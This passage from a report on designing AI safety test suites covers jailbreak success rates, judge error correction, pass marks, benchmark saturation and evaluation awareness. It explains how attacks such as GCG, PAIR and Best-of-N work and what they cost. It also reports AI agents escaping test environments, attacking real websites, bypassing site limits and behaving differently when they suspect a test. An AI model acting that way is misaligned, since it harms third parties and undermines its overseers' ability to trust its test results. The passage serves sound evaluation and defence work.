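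Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports a much larger drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from about 90% refusals in English to 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. This is weak evidence about the effect of language itself, because there are only 14 prompts per language, and the English prompts make the request bluntly while the others use a pretext such as a story or historical question. The software also recognises refusals mostly by English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. A fairer test would use the same pretext in every language and have native speakers judge the answers. That test is still worth running, since none of these West African languages was among the institutes' ten.

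### Realism against containment

Agent tests are most informative when they use real websites and tools, but the agent's mistakes can then affect real systems. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that some of the affected websites belonged to the US government and that the disclosure prompted a White House directive to AI firms to secure their systems.

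A test intended as a simulation can also reach real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models lacked the cyber safeguards of released products because the evaluations were meant to measure what the models could do without those safeguards.

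It is also hard to infer from these runs how a model behaves in use. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a target it would otherwise leave alone. Sun and colleagues, however, expect a model that recognises a test to refuse more often, so their refusal rates may be higher than in ordinary use. A suite should therefore record any description of the environment in the instructions, and run some tasks without mentioning a simulation.

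Testers can keep much of the realism without the danger by recording what an agent tries to do without letting it take effect. Cartagena and Teixeira gave their agents mock tools and scored a forbidden call as soon as the model made it, whether or not the call would have had any effect. A hospital could go further and let its triage assistant read real messages, with patients' privacy protected, while a nurse makes the decisions and the software only records what the assistant would have done. This tests the assistant on real inputs, but it can't show how patients would respond to the assistant's questions. To test that, the hospital needs actors or a copy of the system with invented patients.

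A few supervised trials in real conditions can show how far to trust a simulation. Six of the models in the robot study also controlled a physical robot. They refused 18% of trials when they commanded the position of its grippers, compared with 19% in simulation. Three of them also commanded its joints directly, and refused 41% of those trials, compared with 31% in simulation. The gap arose partly because GPT-6 Astra refused half of its real toaster trials, saying it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool. No model controlling the simulated robot's grippers or joints had raised that objection. For websites, an equivalent test would be a few runs on sites whose owners have agreed, with a person approving each action that submits or changes anything.

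Containment also needs its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. If a suite uses a system like this, its results should list the runs that were ended separately, because counting them as safe would credit the model for actions the containment blocked, and leaving them out would remove some of the worst behaviour from the results.

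## Scoring the results and setting a pass mark

An attack success rate depends on whether testers count attempts or requests, and on how many attempts each request gets. It also leaves out the resources the attacker used, how much harm a success would do and how often the judge was wrong. Whoever sets a pass mark has to decide how to handle these points first, because each can change whether a system passes.

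### What a success rate leaves out

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2, an open-weight model. Huang and colleagues had reported an 89% success rate for their own method, which varies the settings a model uses to choose its words, and 31% for GCG, which uses gradients to compute a string of characters to add to the request. But GCG got one answer per request, while Huang's method got 392, and a program picked the most harmful one. An attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

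Much of an attack's success can come from repeated tries. The same team sent 160 undisguised requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge called harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model with about as many tries, though with a different judge, and most of the others stayed below 60%. A suite that allows many tries should therefore repeat the plain requests the same number of times as a control.

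Severity is harder to score. One of the 160 "harmful" requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules. A plain success rate counts a dating tip the same as instructions for a nerve agent. Testers could weight each request by its possible harm, but people will disagree about the weights, and readers can't see the weights in a single total. We prefer to report each kind of harm separately, with its own limit.

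### Measuring the attacker's effort

Tries also differ in how much computation they need. A template attack wraps the request in ready-made text, while a single step of GCG tests 128 candidate strings on the model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares such attacks by counting floating-point operations, the individual steps of a computer's arithmetic. Processing $L$ tokens (word fragments) with a model of $N$ parameters takes about $2NL$ operations. For 250 tokens and 4 billion parameters, that is 2 trillion operations, or 2 TFLOPs.

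Suppose an attacker may take up to $\lambda$ steps at each of $n$ requests and stops at the first success. Write $t_i$ for the step at which request $i$ first succeeds (infinite if it never does), $k_i$ for the number of steps the attacker takes at that request (the smaller of $\lambda$ and $t_i$), and $c_t$ for the cost of step $t$. The share of requests broken and the average compute spent per request are

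$$\hat R(\lambda)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[t_i\le\lambda],\qquad \bar C(\lambda)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(c_1+c_2+\dots+c_{k_i}\big).$$

The *risk-compute curve* plots $\hat R$ against $\bar C$ as $\lambda$ grows. The *compute to 50% risk* is the point on it where half the requests have fallen:

$$C_{50}=\min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\}.$$

For example, suppose an attack is run on four requests and each step uses 5 TFLOPs. The attack succeeds at the first step on one request, at the second step on another, at the fourth step on a third, and never on the last. If the attacker is allowed two steps per request, it takes 1, 2, 2 and 2 steps, an average of 1.75, and succeeds on half the requests. $C_{50}$ is therefore $1.75\times 5=8.75$ TFLOPs.

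Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and on a version with extra safety training. The third, PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, and counts as successful if it works within ten steps.

| Attack | Success, original | Success, safety-trained | $C_{50}$, original (TFLOPs) | $C_{50}$, safety-trained (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
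| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 |

Testing with PAIR alone would suggest that the safety training helped, while testing with GCG alone would suggest that it did harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which consisted of attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG's strings look like gibberish. Real attackers can choose their method, so the most useful single figure is the least compute that any of the attacks requires. The safety training raised this figure from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, or by about 16%.

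"Not reached" means only that ten steps weren't enough, and Huang and colleagues ran GCG for 500. The measure also favours large models. Across three sizes of an older Qwen model, $C_{50}$ under GCG rose twentyfold from the smallest to the largest, but the largest has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 15 times as much computation. Most of the increase therefore comes from the extra computation needed to run a larger model, although GCG's success rate also fell from 99% to 73%. The absolute figures need care too, because by the paper's own formula one call to its judge should take about 32 TFLOPs, which is more than some of the totals in the table. Computing power also doesn't measure the skill of a person who thinks up a good disguise, so AISI records experts' hours instead.

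FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. Its headline costs of about \$58 for Grok 4.5 and \$278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are averages, which divide the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and ten successes may be ten versions of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of finding a first jailbreak in a given domain:

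$$\text{cost}=c\,\big[K_1+s\,(K_2-K_1)\big]\cdot\frac{V}{W}\cdot D.$$

The attacker tests each variant on $K_1=8$ requests, then tests only the promising share $s$ further, up to a total of $K_2=103$ requests each. That is enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. Let $c$ be the price of one attempt, $V$ the number of variants in the pool, and $W$ the number expected to pass both stages. $D$ is at least 1 and grows when the successful variants resemble one another. With made-up values of $c=\$0.10$, $V=1{,}000$, $W=20$, $s=5\%$ and $D=1$, the attacker tests 50 variants at an average of 12.75 attempts each and pays about \$64. Without the first stage, the bill would be \$515.

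By this formula, a first jailbreak costs between \$102 and \$206 for Grok 4.5 and between \$307 and \$581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in every domain except biology. Where random search found nothing, Timm and colleagues give a lower bound of \$14,200. This bound is the same for every such model and domain, and it doesn't change if the attacker skips the quick check, even though skipping it raises Grok 4.5's median cost from \$164 to \$925. We read it as "none found" rather than as a price. It applies, at most, to someone drawing random variants from FAR.AI's toolkit, and a skilled attacker with another method might pay far less.

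### Confidence bounds for rare successes

If each try has an independent chance $p$ of success, the probability of seeing no success in $n$ tries is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 1,000 tries, $p_{\max}$ is 0.3%. Lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 tries. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, as FAR.AI's did, a 0.3% bound on detected successes becomes a 0.39% bound on all successes.

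The tries must also be independent. Suppose a tester sends 50 messages about each of 20 poisons, and the model either answers every message about a given poison or refuses them all. The test then contains 20 independent tries rather than 1,000, so the upper bound is 14%.

A standard should specify whether its pass mark applies to the measured rate or to the upper bound. Suppose the limit is 1% and a model's true rate is 2%. If the rule is "at most one success in 100 tries", the model passes 40% of the time. If the upper bound must be below 1%, the tester needs about 300 tries without a success, and the model passes only 0.2% of the time. But a good model with a true rate of 0.3% would fail that test more often than not. A longer test that permits a few successes passes more good models and still catches bad ones, so the people setting the standard have to weigh the extra tries against the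 risk of wrong verdicts.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. *Sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of true successes that the judge flags, and *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of failures that it correctly leaves alone. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

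Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

FAR.AI's testers compared their automated judge with human verdicts on 600 answers. The judge missed 23.6% of the true successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures, so $q_1=0.764$ and $q_0=0.977$. Correcting for these errors changes an observed success rate of 50% to $0.477/0.741$, or 64%, and an observed rate of 3% to $0.007/0.741$, or about 1%. The first rate rises because misses outnumber false alarms when successes are common, and the second falls because the reverse is true when they are rare. In 1,000 attempts with an observed rate of 3%, the judge flags 30 answers, about 23 of them wrongly.

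The judge's error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers in the test, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of true successes and failures in the human-labelled sample (246 and 354 for FAR.AI). Even with unlimited test data, their method gives a 95% interval of about 60% to 69% for the first corrected rate and 0% to 3% for the second.

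These corrections also assume that the judge errs as often in the test as in the labelled sample, which is doubtful here when rates are low. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI's testers chose about as many flagged answers as unflagged ones, and people found that 58 of the 206 unflagged answers (28%) were successes. If the judge flagged only 3% of these models' answers in a full test, and 28% of the rest were also successes, the true rate would be near 30% instead of 1%. But people found no successes in 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the low figure is more plausible for models like those. Testers should draw the labelled sample at random or reweight it to match the test.

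Misses also raise the true success rate an attack needs to reach a threshold. FAR.AI's bar for a universal jailbreak is 54 flagged answers out of 72, or 75%. By the formula, an observed 75% corresponds to a true rate of 98%. If an attack worked on all 72 requests, the judge would flag 55 answers on average. If the judge's errors are independent, that attack would fall short of the bar about a third of the time.

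In biology, the judge missed 33% of successes. A perfect biology jailbreak would therefore score about 67% on average and reach the threshold less than one time in ten. This weakens FAR.AI's finding that random search produced no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. But the 33% figure comes from only 60 successes, and the true miss rate could be as low as 23%. There is also separate evidence of strong defences, since the four services blocked between 81% and 100% of undisguised biology requests before the model could answer. Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect the comparison between models. They may be right, but a standard that applies a fixed threshold should still correct each score for missed successes first.

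FAR.AI's judge agreed with people on 89% of answers, but other judges do much worse. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open-weight models gave under five kinds of attack. On a selection of answers that was half harmful and half harmless, four widely used judges did little better on average than guessing. Adjusting the judges' thresholds didn't help. Combining the judges didn't help either, because they often gave the same wrong verdict.

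That result probably makes the judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. But that earlier judge did perform badly, since people considered only 22% of the answers it flagged to be harmful. Nobody labelled the unflagged answers, so the study can't show how many harmful answers that judge missed.

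False alarms inflate an attack's success rate most when the attacker gets many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers, independently each time, it has a 90% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. Schwinn and colleagues found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly garbled copies of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They corrected each rate by multiplying it by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back harmful answers the judge missed, so it can only lower a rate.

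The paper that introduced ReliableBench, a set of 41 requests on which judges are more accurate, recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting it as broken. Judges' average accuracy on ReliableBench is still only 70%, and a suite that dropped every hard-to-judge request could drop some of the harms that matter most. For a pass or fail decision, people should check the flagged answers and a random sample of the others.

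Correction can also fail when the judge errs differently on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet it reports success rates of 46% and 60%, because it misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case, using exam questions with known answers. It measures a judge's quality by $J=q_0+q_1-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, the comparison favoured the wrong model with high statistical confidence. Because the correction divides by $J$,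 a small error in the assumed rates causes a large error in the corrected score when $J$ is low.

A standard should therefore require human labels and a reported $J$ for each system. Without the labels, even a perfect result means little. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions and found that the judge recognised only about a fifth of known failure patterns. It concludes that a reported failure rate of 0% from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true rate.

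### Where to put the pass mark

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard bases its pass mark on defences that several developers already deploy. This makes the pass mark easy to justify, because developers can hardly call it unattainable and nobody has to estimate how many people might die. But without that estimate, the pass mark can't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It is also the same for models with little knowledge of weapons as for models with a great deal.

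The alternative is to tie the pass mark to the harm a model could enable. Suppose 20,000 patients use the hospital's triage assistant in a year, 1% of them try to jump the queue, and the hospital will tolerate two successes. At most 1% of those 200 patients may then succeed. If each makes thirty attempts, at most about one attempt in 3,000 may succeed. The vendor could support a claim that the assistant meets this limit with 300 simulated patients, each making thirty attempts without success.

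Nobody has comparable figures for biological weapons, so developers use the model's capabilities as a substitute. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, every developer policy in its original 2024 review set thresholds for capabilities such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, and called for stronger safeguards as models approached those thresholds. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such thresholds as easier to measure than risk itself but less direct.

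The two approaches can give different results for the same model. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) notes that Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it added precautionary safeguards. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for that model in several of these domains. The model therefore fails a floor based on common defences, but it might pass a level tied to harm if the regulator accepted the developer's own assessment of its capabilities. The choice between these pass marks depends largely on who makes that assessment and whether outsiders can check it.

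MLCommons grades systems against a reference system, and public leaderboards rank them. These comparisons help buyers choose between products, but they don't show whether any product is good enough. If rank decided which systems passed, the best of a weak group would pass, and if every developer cut back on safeguards, the ranking might not change. Small differences in score can also be noise, as with the top three models on FORTRESS. We would require every system to meet the floor, add stricter levels for models with dangerous capabilities, and use ranks only to choose among those that pass.

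### GovAI's safeguard levels

In June 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research group, published a detailed attempt to connect required safeguards to possible harm. The report covers biological misuse and makes seven recommendations under four principles.

| Principle | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Comparability across companies (1–2) | Report results on shared benchmarks, with a breakdown by biological risk category and the rate of false positives on harmless prompts. Report in a standard form how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have. |
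| The deployment environment (3) | Report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, not once per model. |
| Safeguards that change over time (4–5) | Specify how requirements rise as the model's potential help with biological misuse grows, even within one capability tier. Report how the company reassesses its safeguards after new findings. |
| Legitimate science (6–7) | Give vetted researchers access as models become more capable. Add other oversight wherever this access relaxes the model's restrictions. |

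Most jailbreak scores leave out how well a model performs after a bypass, so the recommendation to report this is useful. Two models may be equally easy to break, but one may then give a competent answer and the other a useless one. The recommendation about rising requirements would stop a developer from keeping the same safeguards while its model became more capable but stayed below the next threshold.

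GovAI notes that current evaluations mostly test model-level safeguards and neglect others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would combine results from all the layers and indicate which kinds of attacker a deployment is adequately protected against. One level might be enough against a lone novice but not against a well-funded group.

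A level should be based on attacks against the complete system, with each layer's score reported to explain the result, because the layers' scores can't be reliably combined. Suppose a filter lets through 10% of attacks and a monitor misses 20%. Multiplying these rates gives 2% for attacks that get past both, but this is correct only if the monitor also misses 20% of the attacks that beat the filter. If the same disguise fools both, the figure is 10%. Averaging the layers' scores is worse, because excellent filters could offset a lack of checks on who opens an account, even if an attacker needs only an account with relaxed restrictions.

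### Wrongful refusals and the worst group

BioTIER could supply the false-positive rates that GovAI asks for, because Marshall and colleagues built it to measure both harmful answers and wrongful refusals in biology. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts. For ordinary users, a model should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144, which include borderline questions such as requests for general or widely known facts about a dangerous subject. The rates of harmful answers and wrongful refusals need separate limits, because a model that refused everything would get 73% if a tester pooled all the prompts into one score.

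The right answer can also depend on who asks. Of the 398 prompts to refuse, 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, and the other 149 concern research with both legitimate and harmful uses. Marshall and colleagues suggest that verified scientists should get answers to those 149. Refusing one of them would then be correct on the public service but wrong on the scientists' version, so testers have to state which version a pass mark applies to.

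Averages across topics hide weaknesses, as averages across hospitals do. For the safety-trained Qwen3-4B, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach 50% risk with template attacks varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. Harassment took the most compute and cybercrime the least. Someone who only wants help with cybercrime needs only the compute for that category, so the pass mark should apply to the worst category.

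When categories are small, though, the worst result may be due to chance. Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 10% in each of ten categories, and each category is tested with 20 independent requests. The chance that at least one category shows a rate of 20% or more is 76%. A standard that judges systems by their worst category should therefore set a minimum number of requests per category and retest any category that fails with new requests. It should score wrongful refusals by category in the same way. An assistant that seldom refuses harmless questions on average may still turn away many patients who ask about overdoses or write in a less common language, and the hospital won't notice unless it counts those patients separately.

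## Keeping the suite current and hard to game

Passing a test suite is informative only while the tests can still reveal weaknesses. Once a suite is public, developers can study it, attackers can switch to other methods, and later models may train on copies of its items that have spread across the web. A standard therefore has to specify who maintains the suite and how often they update it.

### How a suite goes stale

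Attack lists go out of date because developers patch the listed attacks and other people invent new ones. FAR.AI's tests in June and July 2026 found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 3 August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cited a universal jailbreak that had made the model help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

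*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen them. If a quarter of the questions have leaked and it gets all of those right, it scores $0.25+0.75\times 0.60$, or 70%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, increasingly reflect whether a model has trained on the code repositories behind the test. Safety tests can leak too, and a model trained on their harmful requests may refuse those but still answer new ones.

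A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores are too close to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues measure this closeness with an index from 0 to 1. If $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores on a test with $n$ items, the index is

$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right],\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}.$$

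With 400 items and scores of 92% and 90%, $S$ is 0.95, which counts as very high on the paper's scale. The index uses $\sqrt{n}$ so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. The usual statistical formula uses $n$ instead and would give 0.38, which counts as moderate. Only 18% of the benchmarks fall in the same class under both formulas, so a standard that uses the index to trigger a revision has to specify the formula in advance.

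Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an $S$ of at least 0.7. This included 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those over five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated, since a larger $n$ gives a lower $S$ for the same scores.

Saturation can mean that models have mastered a task, but in a security test it may only mean that the list of attacks is out of date. Frontier models now resist nearly all of AgentDojo's built-in attacks, for example, but adaptive attackers still succeed.

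### Cyber tests in 2026

Tests of hacking skill measure how well a model attacks other systems, not how well it resists attack. They still matter here because a pass mark tied to a model's dangerous capabilities depends on them. Many of these tests became too easy for models in 2026. The co-founder of Armadin, a red-teaming firm, said its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*).

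AISI had a similar experience with private tests. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

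The result doesn't show that the public version of either model could break into a real company, because AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test can also still separate models by cost. A solution cost a median of about \$429 for GPT-6 Astra and \$168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a suite that records cost as well as success will stay informative for longer.

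A test also stays useful longer if it includes tasks that no model can yet do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, which has four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so test designers should check their difficulty levels against models' results.

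### When models recognise a test

A model with *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a test, may behave better during tests than in ordinary use. Experiments on 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) confirm that it occurs in such models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model said too often that it was in a test.

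It is less clear how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, both in single exchanges and while they controlled robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task could prompt both suspicion and caution. In another episode, a model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to carry out a hazardous pour, and did so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. It also cites researchers who trained a model to behave differently in tests, so a large effect is possible.

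The more often the model recognises the test, the more this distorts its score. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 24% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 39% of all others. If it recognises a fifth of a suite's items, the measured rate will be 36%, close to the true 39%. If it recognises nine tenths, the measured rate will be 25.5%.

A suite's maintainers should therefore measure how easily models recognise its items as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) provides software for this that works with any test written for the Inspect evaluation framework. The maintainers could then rewrite the items that models recognise most often. They shouldn't rely on models to mention that they recognise a test, because some models seldom show their reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without saying so.

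### What the impossibility theorems prove

Vassilev (2025), who also led the work on NIST's taxonomy, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no developer can build guardrails that stop every attack, including future ones. If they could, much of this upkeep would be unnecessary. Vassilev adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

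Vassilev first assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its guardrails are a finite program, called the checker, which confirms a statement about a prompt only if it can verify a proof of it. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt creates another one.

The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that prints prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, so for any $n$ this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose a program searches for a proof of any such statement for a given $n$ and prints the prompt from the first one it finds. The program has to contain $n$, which takes only about 20 bits when $n$ is a million, and the rest of its code has a fixed length, so for large enough $n$ the whole program is shorter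 than $n$ bits. If it found a proof, it would print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. For such $n$, the checker can therefore never confirm any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

Vassilev's argument doesn't support its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statements that the checker can't confirm are about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without determining that length. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts in the proof as ones that the policy blocks. A filter that refuses everything is finite and lets no attack through, so a stronger theorem would have to assume that the system also answers legitimate requests.

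Vassilev extends the result to real systems, which limit prompt length. But that limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones exists in principle. Vassilev also points out that the practical obstacle is the size of that list. A message of 100 tokens, each chosen from 50,000, can take about $10^{470}$ forms, which is too many to check.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a narrower result without this gap. In its setting, an AI agent writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each may run. The theorem assumes that the programs can express any computation and have no limits on time or memory. It also assumes that a machine can check the evidence for every approval in finite time. Under these assumptions, no rulebook can approve every program that never takes a forbidden action and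 reject all the others.

For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open a safe only if it finds one. It never opens the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The general proof replaces the search with an arbitrary computation, because no method can confirm that a computation will run forever in every case where it does. A gatekeeper can still prove a program unsafe by running it until it opens the safe.

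Partial guarantees are still possible. If every program must stop after a set number of steps, the gatekeeper can decide each case by running the program in isolation for that many steps. In the worst case, no checker that is always right can be much faster. A gatekeeper can also approve only programs of a simple, recognisable kind and reject the rest, including some safe ones. The hospital could restrict its triage assistant to two actions, opening the current patient's record and choosing one of five urgency levels. Software could check every action against that rule, but it couldn't check whether the chosen level was right.

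The theorem also doesn't establish how often a gatekeeper will fail. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each for 128 steps exposed every program known to be unsafe. The difficult cases are mostly programs written to defeat the gatekeeper.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, argue that no finite list of passed tests proves that an unbounded system is safe, however good the search. They discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws.

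NIST announced Vassilev's paper in June 2026 as support for replacing a "one and done" security model with continuous monitoring and updating. Vassilev recommends that organisations search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

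The advice is sound, but the record of broken defences supports it better than the theorem does. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Faster repairs also raise the cost per attacker. If a jailbreak costs \$8,000 in expert time but 100 people use it before the developer blocks it, the cost is only \$80 per person.

### Hidden items, new versions and retests

Keeping test items private makes them harder to train on. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, too few to show that privacy doesn't help. A private test can also saturate because models have improved at the task.

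Test items are hard to keep secret because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers, where they may stay in the logs. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the items or training on them. Testers can also run the system themselves, as NIST does in its continuing face recognition evaluations, using images that the developers haven't seen. AI companies will be reluctant to hand over their best models, but a public institute could ask for a separate copy of the service with logging turned off.

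The test's owner may also have a conflict of interest. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks models on 100 private hacking exercises, and the best model solves only 22. The same company sells exercises for training AI models. A model trained on those could learn the style of the test without seeing any of its items.

Rotating the test items limits the damage from a leak, but someone has to keep writing new ones and checking that they are as hard as the old ones. Software can generate variants with little effort, but people still have to check them.

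Scheduled versions show buyers which result is current. Each version has to specify the test items and the adapter, which is the software that connects the model to the test. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measured GPT-6 Astra at 63%, and at 99% with a new adapter. Formal standards take a long time to revise, especially in Europe, so a standard should set the procedure and let a maintenance body change the items.

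A pass applies only to the version of the model and filters that was tested, so developers should retest after every significant change. An automated retest is fairly cheap, but a new round of expert attacks is not. Retests give developers a way to cheat. If a borderline model has a 40% chance of passing each time, a developer that can try five times and report only the best result has a 92% chance of reporting a pass. The standard should therefore require developers to register every attempt in advance and report all the results.

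### A channel for reporting jailbreaks

Many new attacks will come from people who don't work on the suite. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these people often have no safe way to report what they find. In August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Their reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons accept only approved researchers, who must sign broad non-disclosure agreements. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

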